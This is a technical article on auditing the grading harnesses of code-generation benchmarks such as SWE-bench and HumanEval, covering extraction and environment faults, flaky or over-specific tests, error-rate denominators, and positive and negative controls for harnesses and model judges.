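# When the test harness and the reviewer disagree: auditing pass rates in code-generation evaluations

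## What a grading harness measures and where its verdict can go wrong

Code-generation evaluations measure how well AI models write software. The model returns code for each programming task, and a program called the grading harness builds the code, runs tests on it and records a pass or a fail. The pass rate is the share of tasks recorded as passes. AI developers publish pass rates when they release a model, and buyers and forecasters use them to compare models.

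Some tasks are small, such as the 164 problems in the widely used HumanEval set, which each require one Python function. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that the extended version, HumanEval+, has about 764 test cases per problem, up from about ten in the original. Other tasks require a change to a large existing codebase. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, began with bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, and its harness now handles other languages too. The model edits the project's files, and the harness grades the resulting patch, which is the list of lines added and removed. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how 93 software developers screened the tasks for fairness, which led to a set of 500 called SWE-bench Verified.

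On larger tasks, a model usually works inside an agent scaffold, software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many turns. The scaffold helps produce the code, and the grading harness evaluates it afterwards. Some authors also call the scaffold a harness, so it is worth checking which one they mean.

### One submission, step by step

A harness records a pass only if every step between the model's answer and the final tally succeeds, so a recorded fail doesn't necessarily mean the code has a bug. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* divides the process into set-up, patch application, test execution, grading and reporting. Dividing it more finely makes it easier to see where correct work can be recorded as a failure.

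The harness first has to extract the code from the model's answer. Models surround code with explanation or markdown fences (the rows of backticks that mark a code block), or put it inside a JSON record because the prompt asked for one. In JSON a line break becomes a short escape code, and models sometimes escape it twice. The extracted program is then one long line with stray backslashes, which Python cannot run. *Compound Prompt Constraints* reports near-zero pass rates where the extraction code does not repair this. Formatting problems can also lower one model's score without affecting another's. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), two fine-tuned versions of a model had learned to write fences, which the base model never did, and the paper attributes the lower raw score of one fine-tuned version to formatting. Some harnesses have no separate outcome for a failed extraction.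 The one documented in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) grades a reply without a code block as if it were code, and the reply fails.

Next the code has to go into a file or a repository. SWE-bench copies the patch into a container, an isolated Linux environment with the project inside, and tries to apply it. A patch identifies where each change goes by the lines around it, so a correct fix may not apply if those lines are slightly wrong. The source code in SWE-bench's *Harness API* tries four commands in turn, from a strict one to one that tolerates some mismatch. A failed attempt can leave the patch partly applied, which makes every later command fail too, so the current version restores the original files between attempts. The version for Modal, a cloud service, tries only two of the commands. A patch that needs one of the other two could therefore reach the tests on a local machine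 but count as a failure in the cloud.

The project also needs its libraries, in versions that work together. SWE-bench provides a prebuilt container image for each task, but the research institute Epoch AI still leaves out 16 of the 500 Verified tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the typical causes as tests that need network access and project versions that clash with the dependencies the task specifies. On such tasks, the tests can fail regardless of what the model wrote.

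Compilation can also fail because of the build tool. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) describes a Java task whose evaluation script used mvnd, a variant of the Maven build tool that runs as a background process. Mvnd timed out while starting up, but all 10 tests passed with ordinary Maven.

The tests then run under limits on time and memory. The SWE-bench harness measures elapsed time, and according to SWE-bench, too many parallel workers slow an evaluation down as they compete for the same machine. A correct patch can therefore time out because of the other workers' load. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* reports a small case in which the tests for one HumanEval+ problem time out intermittently. A byte-identical program passed in one evaluation and failed in another, which moved one score from 0.616 to 0.612. Resources can matter far more on agent tasks. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure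 noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and least resources. The gap between the top models on such leaderboards is often smaller than that.

After the tests run, a parser extracts test names and results from the log. Test runners format their output differently, so a parser written for one can miss results from another. *SWE-Cycle* reports tasks from the Java project Apache Lucene in which the test framework reported that all 108 tests passed, but the evaluation recorded no success because its parser was written for Maven output and Lucene builds with Gradle. (The current SWE-bench source gives Lucene a Gradle parser.) In SWE-bench's code, a required test that is missing from the log normally counts as failed, but for six JavaScript projects it counts as passed. A missing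 result can therefore cause a correct solution to fail or an incorrect one to pass.

*UTBoost* (2025) reports that the original SWE-bench parser missed 55 tests in a single Django task. A better parser changed the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. After the correction, 79 patches that had passed turned out to be wrong.

The SWE-bench harness marks a task as resolved only if every required test passes, and it has no third outcome for a run that ended because of a machine fault. The current version searches the logs for signs of trouble, such as a memory allocation failure or a lost connection to the container software, and labels those runs, but it still counts them as unresolved. A classifier that could remove runs from the score could also remove genuine failures. The drawback is that the record mixes up "the framework crashed" with "the solution is wrong", which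 *SWE-Cycle* objects to.

The last step is to average the results, which requires choosing which tasks to count. If tasks that cannot run are included, the model gets a zero for each. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI counts 484. OpenAI counted 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic counted 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but all 500 for later releases. The choice seems to make little difference in practice. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out the 16 tasks it excludes would move GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8% on one leaderboard, and that the difference could not exceed 3.2 points even for a model that solved all the other tasks.

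### The two sets of tests

All of these faults can occur with perfectly good tests. The tests are a further source of error, and to see why, it helps to know where they come from. Each SWE-bench task starts from a pull request, a proposed change that a human developer submitted and the project accepted. The pull request contains the fix, which becomes the task's reference solution (the "gold patch"), and usually some new or altered tests. The benchmark sorts the tests into two sets:

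- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in. They check that the patch solves the issue.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the human fix. They check that the patch has not broken anything else.

A submission has to pass both sets, and the model sees neither the tests nor the discussion in the pull request.

The human developer wrote the new tests to check one particular change, so any choice the developer happened to make can become a requirement. OpenAI, which has since audited SWE-bench Verified and its successor SWE-Bench Pro and stopped recommending either, writes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that such tests exist "to validate a specific change, rather than to define an implementation-agnostic standard".

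A scikit-learn task is a clear example of this. The issue reports that a function ignores its "copy" argument. After some discussion, the developers decided to deprecate the argument, and the test checks for a deprecation warning with their exact wording. As OpenAI points out, the issue doesn't mention a warning. A model that made the argument work would fail the test, even though that is a sensible fix.

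A working patch can fail just because it gives a function a different name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the Python checker pylint whose test file imports get_annotation, a function that the human developer introduced and the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem under another name causes an import error before any test in the file can run. The article also describes a task from the mathematics library SymPy whose pull request fixed three issues. The tests cover all three, but the model is given the description of only one.

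PASS_TO_PASS tests are less prone to this because they check existing behaviour, which the model can study in the code. But they can still reject sound work. Epoch AI notes that a model might rename a method during a sensible reorganisation and fail because the tests still use the old name.

If mismatched tests are common, the failures they cause should concentrate in the tests for the new behaviour. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) found evidence of this in patches from 30 leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified, using AI judges to flag tasks whose tests require more than the issue does. On flagged tasks, 90% of 2,434 failing patches failed only the tests for the requested change, compared with 51% of 812 on tasks that no judge flagged. This does not prove that the 90% were correct, since a patch can leave everything else intact and still fail to fix the bug.

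Small tasks have the same weakness. MBPP, another set of short Python problems, grades answers with assertions that call a function by name. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) reports that adding the expected name to each prompt raised a Qwen base model's Pass@128, the share of problems on which at least one of 128 attempts passes, from 12.45% to 79.38%. Most of the original shortfall came from function names that didn't match the tests.

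Writing more tests does not solve this and can make things worse. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the Verified tests to catch wrong patches that the originals had missed. In one task, from the test framework pytest, the human fix shortened displayed values to 42 characters. The issue did not ask for that, and the standard setting is 240, but the strengthened tests required the human developer's choice and rejected correct alternatives. Weak tests, however, let wrong patches pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which, on average, 7.8% of the patches that passed were incorrect. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to fixed tests being too rigid to accommodate the many valid solutions to open-ended tasks.

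### Three verdicts on the same code

An evaluator may have two other verdicts besides the harness verdict. The reviewer verdict comes from a person who reads the code and, if necessary, runs it. The self-reported verdict is the model's own account, typically a closing message that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. A model working on SWE-bench has no access to the tests that the harness will run, so even an accurate "all tests pass" refers to other tests.

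None of the three is ground truth. A careful reviewer usually gets closest, but how close depends on the question the reviewer answers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and decided whether they would merge them. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the harness pass rate. They rejected some patches because the code did not work and others for poor style. They also accepted only 68% of the human reference patches they reviewed, all of which the projects had already merged, and the 24-point gap is adjusted for this. A merge decision is therefore stricter and noisier than a judgement of correctness. When checking a harness, "correct" should mean that the code does what the task asked and breaks nothing else.

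Under that definition, the harness can be wrong by failing correct work (a false rejection) or by passing wrong work (a false acceptance). Many authors, including Lu and colleagues, call these false negatives and false positives, respectively.

An invented example shows how the two combine. Suppose a model makes 500 runs and someone knows for certain which solutions are correct. (In practice evaluators have to estimate this from a reviewed sample.)

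| Invented example | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness records pass | 270 | 30 (false acceptances) | 300 |
| Harness records fail | 40 (false rejections) | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 310 | 190 | 500 |

The harness pass rate is 300/500, or 60%. The true rate is 310/500, or 62%. The harness looks accurate, yet 70 of its 500 verdicts are wrong. The errors mostly cancel, because the gap between the two rates depends only on the difference between false rejections and false acceptances:

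true rate = harness rate + (false rejections − false acceptances) / runs = 60% + (40 − 30)/500 = 62%.

An evaluator who checked only the failures would find the 40 false rejections, add them to the 300 passes and publish a pass rate of 68%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 60%.

### Which false negative rate?

How often does this harness reject correct work? There are three defensible answers, all with the same 40 runs on top.

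| Denominator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 40/500 | 8% |
| Harness failures | 40/200 | 20% |
| Correct solutions | 40/310 | 12.9% |

The 8% is the number of percentage points that false rejections take off the pass rate. The 20% is the chance that a randomly chosen failure is a false rejection. The 12.9% is the chance that a correct solution fails, which statisticians call the false negative rate. Authors also use that term for other quantities, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a quoted "false negative rate".

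The 20% figure also doesn't carry over to other models. Suppose the harness has the same error rates, failing 12.9% of correct solutions and passing 30 of every 190 wrong ones, and grades a stronger model with 450 correct solutions out of 500. It would then fail about 58 correct solutions and 42 wrong ones, so more than half of the recorded failures would be correct work even though the harness hadn't changed. Real error rates probably shift somewhat from model to model, but it is hard to avoid the general effect that false rejections make up a larger share of a better model's failures.

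Published figures mix these denominators. METR reports a false-negative rate of 3.7%, or 1 in 27. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the harness had failed, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where the harness had rejected valid work. This rate corresponds to the 20% in the example, although METR counted issues and the example counts runs. It is also highly uncertain because it rests on a single case. *SWE-ABS* inspected its strengthened tests and found that 53 of 500 tasks, or 10.6%, had tests tied to details of the human fix. This is a share of tasks, which *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) distinguishes from the share of valid patches that the tests reject.

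The denominator can also get lost when somebody retells a result. The startup Datacurve used a language model to check the SWE-Bench Pro harness's verdicts on a sample of runs. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that the harness "rejected correct implementations 24% of the time" and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. These figures fit the article's overall error rate of 32% if both are shares of all reviewed runs, because they then add up to about 32%. Read literally, 24% would be a share of correct solutions, like the 12.9% above, and the overall rate would have to lie between 8.5% and 24%. So 24% corresponds to the 8% in the example, and the harness must have rejected more than 24% of the correct solutions.

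## Testing the harness with solutions known to be right or wrong

An evaluator can find many of these errors without any model output, by grading code known to be correct (a positive control) and code known to be wrong (a negative control). It is best to run both before looking at any model's score. Someone who has seen the scores will tend to investigate the surprising ones, and their choice of which tasks to repair or drop can then favour one model.

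| Code to grade | Expected verdict | Usual meaning of any other verdict | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | Broken environment, scorer bug, too little time or memory, or a faulty reference | Repair and rerun; failing that, drop the task for every model and report it |
| Other correct solutions | Pass | The tests require something the task does not state | Loosen the test or add the requirement to the prompt |
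| Unmodified or empty code | Fail, after the tests have run | The tests do not check the requested change | Replace the tests or drop the task |
| Program that exits cleanly without doing the work | Fail | The harness treats the absence of an error as a pass | Require evidence that the tests finished |
| Plausible wrong answer | Fail | The tests are too weak | Add a test, then regrade the correct solutions |
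| Any of the above, repeatedly | Same verdict every time | Flaky test or unstable machine | Fix the cause or remove the test |

### Reference solutions

The reference solutions should go through the same steps as a model's answer, including extraction and patch application. Otherwise those steps remain unchecked.

A newly written scorer especially needs this check. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, wanted a score after every round of an agent's revisions. The official SWE-bench harness scores only at the end, so they wrote their own scorer and first ran it on the reference patches for 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. Of the 50 patches, 23 failed because of five faults in the scorer, and these failures would otherwise have counted against the model. The team fixed the two faults that affected several tasks, checked the references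 again and rebuilt the pool with 55 tasks. The new pool is weighted towards projects that the scorer handles well, so it may be easier than SWE-bench Lite as a whole. Dropping broken tasks is often the only practical option, but it changes what the pass rate measures.

Established benchmarks can also break on a new machine. *EvolveNet* (2026) ran 400 reference solutions from DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, and 39 failed their own tests. Most of the failures involved Matplotlib, TensorFlow and PyTorch, libraries that are sensitive to the environment. The researchers replaced those problems with others whose solutions passed. They also ran 80 reference patches from SWE-bench Verified, and all of them passed the official harness.

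Sometimes the reference solution is wrong. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) built 179 tasks from private company code and found one defective reference patch this way. *SkillsBench* (2026) rejects any new task whose reference solution fails even one check. That rule is sensible for a benchmark under construction, but someone evaluating on a published benchmark has more reason to repair the task, because every exclusion makes the score harder to compare with other people's.

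A reference solution that passed last year may fail today. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found 28 tasks that needed repair, about a third of the benchmark. In 43% of the 28, something outside the task had changed since release, such as a package version, a public API or a web page. Evaluators should therefore rerun the reference solutions before each new evaluation and pin the versions of each task's dependencies. The most common defect, in 57% of the 28 tasks, was a mismatch between the instructions and the checks. A reference solution can easily pass despite such a mismatch, so running reference solutions is not enough to test the harness.

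### Other correct solutions

A passing reference solution shows only that the tests accept one correct answer. Tests written alongside the reference always fit it, so running it cannot reveal whether they enforce requirements that the task never states. *Position* (2026) proposes replacing such tests with behavioural checks that do not depend on a single reference.

The MBPP result mentioned earlier shows how large the effect can be. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* repeats an earlier evaluation on 421 problems, 164 from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP. Its harness passed all 421 reference solutions, but only 32 of the 257 MBPP problems (12.45%) had a passing answer with the original prompts. When the prompts gave the function names, 204 (79.38%) did.

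Both figures are for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with the same questions and tests and 128 attempts per question. (The paper calls this the "base" model, meaning the instruction-tuned model before the study's further training.) However, the model wrote new answers to a different prompt for the second figure, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the original answers were correct except for the function name. To find that out, an evaluator would have to rename the functions in the saved answers and grade them again.

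Programming competitions are useful for studying this problem because many people solve each task independently. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used CodeContests, a dataset of competition problems with human solutions labelled correct or incorrect. They ran each problem's tests on the solutions labelled correct. For 35 (29%) of the 122 test-set problems with Python 3 solutions, the tests rejected at least one of these solutions.

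They give two causes. Some problems allow several valid outputs for the same input, but the tests accept only one. In other cases, the dataset's creators had produced extra tests by altering existing inputs, and some altered inputs broke the problem's own rules, such as a zero where the description promises a positive number. Correct programs can reasonably behave differently on such inputs. The 29% is a share of problems, not of correct solutions.

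For repository tasks, someone usually has to write the extra solutions. They should work from the task description without seeing the tests or the reference solution, or they may copy the choices that the check is meant to expose. Patches from several models can also be used if a reviewer has confirmed that they are correct. Even two or three solutions per task could reveal that the tests require a particular function name or an exact error message.

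The result for each task is worth recording. About 30 of Arjmandi's 179 repository tasks have tests that import internal names exactly as the reference spells them, which lowers solve rates. Arjmandi did not record which tasks these were, and so could not calculate how the results would change without them.

### Solutions that must fail

The simplest negative control for a repository task is the unmodified code. If it passes, the tests do not check the requested change. If it fails, the evaluator still needs to check why, because a harness that cannot start rejects every solution. *PonyEval* (2026), a benchmark for the programming language Pony, does not treat a build or infrastructure failure at this step as sufficient evidence that the bug is present.

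Other known-wrong programs run without error but do no useful work. The replay study's harness passes a program only if an explicit success signal appears after the tests finish, so a normal exit without the signal counts as a failure. The harness also stores its result-writing function before it runs the model's code, which makes the signal harder to fake. The study's negative controls included programs that returned nothing, exited cleanly or tried to forge the success signal, and all of them failed. According to the paper, these safeguards are not a security boundary against code written to attack the harness.

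Two older scorers from the same project show why testing a harness requires both positive and negative controls. The earlier one could define HumanEval's test function without calling it, and so record false passes. Running a program that does nothing would have exposed this fault. The later one could not process the assertions of eleven HumanEval problems and gave every answer to them a zero, which running the reference solutions would have revealed.

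Plausible wrong answers are harder to find but more informative, because they resemble the mistakes models make. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of game-engine programming, used deliberately broken copies of its reference solutions. Old submissions that a reviewer has found to be wrong also work well. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) also recommends measuring code coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. Coverage can show which code is untested, but a test can execute a line without checking its result.

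Wrong answers that pass seem to be common. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in robot software, cites a study in which 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted at least one incorrect patch. The paper reports that its own benchmark did worse on the same test. It also notes that the human screeners for SWE-bench Verified looked only for tests that reject valid patches.

When the harness accepts a wrong answer, evaluators need a stronger test, but that test may also reject correct solutions, a risk already seen in *SWE-ABS*. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that even after the SWE-ABS developers had revised or removed the tests tied to the human fix, the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Some of those rejected patches may be valid alternatives, so the number alone does not measure how much the tests improved. Evaluators should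 rerun the full set of correct solutions each time they add a test.

### Repeated runs

A single pass or fail may be due to chance. Brown and colleagues graded solutions to SWE-bench Lite repeatedly and found 34 tasks, or 11.3%, on which the same solution sometimes passed and sometimes failed. On 30 of the 34, even the reference solution's results varied.

The other four would have looked stable to anyone who reran only the reference solution. Sometimes the randomness depends on the solution. Two of the Lite tasks involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference solutions sort the items and pass reliably, but some model solutions leave them unsorted and pass only when the order happens to match. Such a solution is wrong only if the task calls for a particular order, so a person has to check. It is therefore worth rerunning several different solutions.

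How many repeats are enough? For *SWE-Bench++* (2025), the developers built each environment three times and ran each reference solution three times in separate containers, keeping only tasks with identical results. The developers of *SWE-sweep* (2026) ran the hidden tests ten times with the reference fix and excluded a task if any of them failed even once. If a test fails at random with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *k* runs in a row, and so escapes notice, is

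(1 − *p*)^*k*.

A flaky test that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three runs in a row and a 60% chance of passing ten. A 95% chance of catching it requires 59 runs. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) warns that even 10,000 runs do not guarantee finding every flaky test. Reading the tests is no substitute for running them because, as *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues, test code often lacks the information needed to tell whether a test is flaky.

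If a task's tests fail a correct solution once in a thousand runs, the effect on the pass rate is negligible. But small risks add up when a task has many required tests. If 200 tests each fail independently once in a thousand runs, a correct solution fails about 18% of the time.

The best response to a flaky test is to fix the cause or remove the test from the required list. If neither is possible, the evaluator can grade each solution several times and take the majority verdict, as Brown and colleagues did with 11 runs. With that many runs, a correct solution that fails one run in five would fail the vote about 1% of the time. Voting helps little when a correct solution fails close to half of its runs.

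Faults can also appear after the controls have passed. Arjmandi had checked that every task's reference solution passed, that its unmodified code failed and that repeated grading gave the same result, but the first full grading pass still produced 85 grader errors because a disk had filled up. After a clean-up, Arjmandi regraded 114 suspect runs and got no errors. Mixing a few reference solutions into each batch of model submissions would help catch similar faults that produce no error. Regrading everything is more thorough. The *GameEngineBench* developers regraded all 1,210 submissions and got the same verdict every time.

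### Invalid code as a control for model judges

Some evaluations replace the tests with a judge, a language model that reads the code and gives a verdict without running it. A judge needs controls as much as a harness does. Code with a syntax error is a clear negative control because Python cannot run it and a parser can identify it with very little computation.

The replay study ended up with this control by accident. It compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with two versions given further training, one rewarded by tests and the other by a judge. In the original run, 0.42% of each trained version's answers were empty or invalid Python. When the study generated new answers from the released models, those shares rose to 63.04% for the test-trained version and 66.90% for the judge-trained one. Most of the invalid answers had a surplus or mismatched closing bracket. The rate for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct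 itself rose only from 0.39% to 0.40%.

The judge, the larger Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, received the problem, the reference solution and the answer, but its scores hardly reflected the damage. When its approval counted as a pass, the judge-trained version's Pass@32 fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%. The judge approved 60.56% of that version's invalid answers. The execution harness passed none of the 70,239 invalid answers from the three models, as expected, because Python has to parse a program before running it.

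*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* also describes an easily copied, controlled version of the experiment, in which one extra bracket was inserted into the untrained model's answers and the same judge graded them again. The approval rate fell from 84.1% to 60.2%. With brackets added to practically every answer, so that none could run, the judge's Pass@32 was still 91.92%, while the execution score was zero. Allowing many attempts hides the problem because one mistaken approval among 32 counts as a success.

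These figures come from one damaged set of models and one family of judges, and the study could not establish what caused the damage because records were missing. A smaller judge from the same family approved 30.4% of the judge-trained version's invalid answers, about half the larger judge's rate, so each judge needs its own check. The paper recommends reporting the share of answers that parse next to any judge-based score. That would have caught this failure, although code that parses can still be wrong.

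The harness also had a serious error in the same comparison. With 128 attempts per problem, the untrained model scored 97.15% with the judge and 44.18% with the tests, a gap of 53 percentage points. But the 44.18% includes the MBPP problems whose prompts lacked function names. Replacing their 32 successes with the 204 from prompts that included the names would raise the test score to about 85% and shrink the gap to about 12 points. This calculation is rough because it combines separate batches of answers, but it suggests that most of the gap for this model came from the missing names.

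### Filtering generated tests

Evaluators who want stronger tests often ask a model to write them, and those tests need controls too. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) generated tests on a large scale for CodeContests problems and used the labelled human solutions as positive and negative controls. A model wrote programs that generate new inputs. The researchers then ran human solutions labelled correct to get the expected outputs, and required at least two to agree on every output.

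They examined a random sample of 300 problems, of which 257 received generated tests. On those 257, the tests had the following effect before any filtering:

| Average share of solutions that pass | Original tests | With generated tests added |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled incorrect | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Labelled correct | 99.99% | 89.98% |

The new tests caught most of the wrong solutions that had passed the earlier tests, but they also failed about a tenth of the supposedly correct ones. Some of those rejections were right. On one problem, the pass rate of the "correct" solutions fell to 92.67%, and manual inspection found bugs in the ones that failed. On another, it fell to 48% because a generated input violated the problem's specification. On a third, only 2 of 17 correct solutions still passed, mostly because the inputs were so large that the others ran out of time.

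The researchers therefore filtered the tests in two steps. They first removed any generated test on which more than 20% of the correct solutions timed out, then any on which more than 40% crashed or gave a wrong answer. To avoid removing too many of a problem's tests, they capped removals at 25% of its generated tests in the first step and 30% of the remainder in the second. They also dropped a whole problem if more than 25% of its correct solutions still failed or more than 5% of its incorrect ones still passed.

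Filtering out tests this way never makes a passing solution fail, but it can let wrong solutions pass as well as right ones. On the problem with 17 correct solutions, the generated tests had also caught the wrong solutions that the original tests missed, which were 5.26% of the total. Chambon and colleagues' plot of 50 problems shows that filtering restores correct solutions on some of them and lets some incorrect solutions pass again. They give no average for either effect, so it is unknown how many incorrect solutions typically pass for each correct one restored. Anyone who filters tests this way should measure the pass rates of correct and incorrect solutions before and after.

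Their manual cases also suggest how to interpret a positive control that fails. If a few unusual solutions fail a valid edge case, they probably contain bugs. If a single test rejects a large group of solutions that pass everything else, the test is more likely to be wrong than the solutions. When many solutions fail many tests, the evidence is ambiguous, and the researchers discarded such problems.

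The researchers had already removed any "correct" solution that failed the original tests, so the remaining ones were bound to pass, and the 99.99% in the table is not evidence that those tests were fair. Their experiment can measure what the new tests do, but it cannot detect the false rejections that Brown and colleagues found in the original CodeContests tests. To check an existing test suite, an evaluator needs correct solutions that were not selected using that suite.

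## Separating compilation, import and extraction failures from wrong code

Controls expose many harness faults early, but others appear only when real submissions arrive. Someone then has to separate submissions that gave wrong answers from those the harness never tested properly.

A reviewer should read the log before the code. Someone who knows that a program failed will look for a bug in it and may well find something that looks like one. The log shows where the run stopped, and if that was before any test ran, the tests provide no evidence about whether the code works.

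In *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026) studied programs that models had translated from one programming language to another. They inspected 150 of about 600 failures by GPT-4o, reading the compilation log first, then the runtime traces and test output, and finally the harness's configuration. They attributed a failure to the evaluation only if the program compiled and passed after they corrected the configuration and left the translated code unchanged. This is a good rule because it tests the diagnosis with a rerun instead of relying on an annotator's opinion. However, the paper gives no total for how many of the 150 failures were caused by the evaluation, and its three annotators read separate subsets, so we don't know how often they would have agreed.

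### Finding where the run stopped

The evaluator needs to find the last step that succeeded. This is fairly easy with SWE-bench because its logs contain fixed messages such as "Patch Apply Failed", "Tests Errored" and "Tests Timed Out", and mark where the test output starts and ends. With other harnesses, the evaluator may have to work from the error messages alone.

| Where the run stopped | Typical sign in the log | Check | Harness artefact if |
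|---|---|---|---|
| Answer not extracted | Empty file, or a syntax error at a backtick or an English word | Compare the saved file with the raw reply | The reply contains complete code that the extractor missed or garbled |
| Dependency missing | "No module named", a missing header, or an undefined reference from the linker | Look up what the task promised | The task promised the library |
| Compile error in the submission | Error at a line the model wrote | Compile the same file with the promised compiler and settings | It compiles |
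| Compile or import error in the test file | Error at a line of the test file, naming something that does not exist | Search the task text and the original code for the name | The name is in neither |
| Tests never collected | "collected 0 items", or a complaint about the test command | Collect the tests with the reference solution in place | The same error appears |
| Log misread | The raw log shows passes that the report lacks | Count the results in both | The counts differ |

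For Python projects that use the test runner pytest, the exit code narrows down the cause further. Code 1 means tests ran and some failed. Code 4 means pytest rejected its command line, and code 5 means it found no tests, so neither usually has much to do with the submission. Code 2 means something interrupted the run, often an error while loading a test file. Either the test setup or the submission can cause that error, because a syntax error in the submission also prevents a test file from loading. The end of the error trace shows which file was at fault.

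Comparing different models' failures on the same task also helps. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) studied eight agents on SWE-bench and found three tasks from the astronomy library Astropy that all eight failed for the same reason. On one task, the harness marked the agents as unresolved even though they passed every test. On the other two, the tests broke during set-up or collection.

A task that every model fails may just be hard, though. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found at least one task that all 30 of their runs failed (two models, three kinds of feedback, five repeats), even though the reference solution passed. The evidence for an artefact is stronger when runs fail with an identical error message at the same step, before any of the submitted code has run.

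### Extraction and missing dependencies

Extraction faults are easy to confirm by comparing the saved file with the raw reply. They are harder to notice in the first place, because an answer damaged during extraction produces an ordinary syntax error.

Similarity scores can sometimes hint at an extraction failure. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on code completion in six languages and measured how closely each completion resembled the reference. Mistral Medium 3.5 had an average similarity between 0.67 and 0.74 in five languages but exactly 0.00 in C#, where none of its first lines matched the reference. Even bad C# shares some words with good C#, so the zero is more likely to come from empty or badly extracted answers than from weak programming.

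Claude Opus 4.7 also did poorly in C#, with a similarity of 0.12 and a pass rate of 9.9%. DevBench treats the agreement between the two measures as confirming a real gap in the model's ability. But both measures start from the same extracted text, so an extraction fault would lower both. Reading a few dozen raw replies would show whether the low scores come from extraction or from the model's code.

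Failures caused by missing dependencies are easier to identify. Many evaluation scripts compile C programs without the flag that links the maths library. Rabbi and colleagues found that programs using the standard mathematics functions then fail at the linking step, even though the model's code compiles. They suggest that harnesses detect missing libraries during set-up and report them separately from translation failures.

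*SWE-Cycle* describes a larger breakdown in JavaScript projects. In about 178 cases, a file that records the state of the installed packages was missing or corrupt after installation, and every later command failed with the same message. The benchmark's judge, a language model that can also run code, gave credit in these cases by reading the patch. That is better than an automatic zero, but rebuilding the environment and running the tests would be safer, because the score would then depend on a test result instead of the judge's opinion.

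The same judge checks an environment by starting the toolchain, then importing the project's core packages, then having the test runner collect the tests without running them. The step that fails shows roughly where the fault is. Whether a dependency failure is an artefact depends on who was supposed to install the dependency. Some of the benchmark's tasks require the agent to build the environment itself, and in those tasks a missing package can be the agent's own mistake.

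### Three errors in the test files

The pylint task mentioned earlier shows how to read an import error. In the issue, a user reports that pyreverse, a tool that draws class diagrams from Python code, ignores type hints. The user gives the example of a class whose constructor takes an argument "a" with the type hint "str", and wants the diagram to show "a : String".

OpenAI reproduces the log of a failed run. It begins with an error "collecting" the test file, and the error trace ends at that file's import line, where Python could not import get_annotation. (Pytest also prints a hint about giving test files valid names, which is irrelevant here.)

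The name get_annotation does not appear in the issue, but the search should also cover the original code. If the function had existed there and the submission had removed it, the same message would have pointed to a model error. Reading the whole import line also helps, because Python stops at the first name it cannot find, and a second missing name would not show up until someone had fixed the first.

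This import error doesn't show whether the patch is valid, because any patch without a function of that name fails the same way. A reviewer could find out by running pyreverse on the example from the issue and checking the output for the requested label.

Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found a similar case in a compiled language. The test for one task in Vuls, a vulnerability scanner written in Go, calls a private helper function named parseRpmQfLine and does not compile if that function is missing. Go builds a package's tests into a single program, so one undefined name stops all of them from running, including the ones that check existing behaviour. The log then contains a failed build and no individual test results, so a submission that preserved the existing behaviour can appear to have broken it.

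A private helper is also harder to work around than a public function, because another programmer might do the same parsing inside a larger function and have nothing that corresponds to parseRpmQfLine. The fairest test would check what the scanner reports, regardless of its internal structure.

The audit's other case involves missing files. Before grading, the harness restores the human developer's version of a test file so that a model cannot pass by editing the tests. For a task from Flipt, a server for switching software features on and off, it restored the test file but not the data files that the test reads, so 29 trials failed. That was nearly every trial of the task, since the audit ran ten model configurations three times each, according to VentureBeat.

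This fault usually appears as a "no such file" error for a path in the test data folder. If the reference patch includes the missing files, the reference solution passes, so running it as a control can miss the fault. Running another correct solution would reveal it. A single omission caused all 29 failures, so grouping failures by task and error message before reading any of them closely saves a lot of work.

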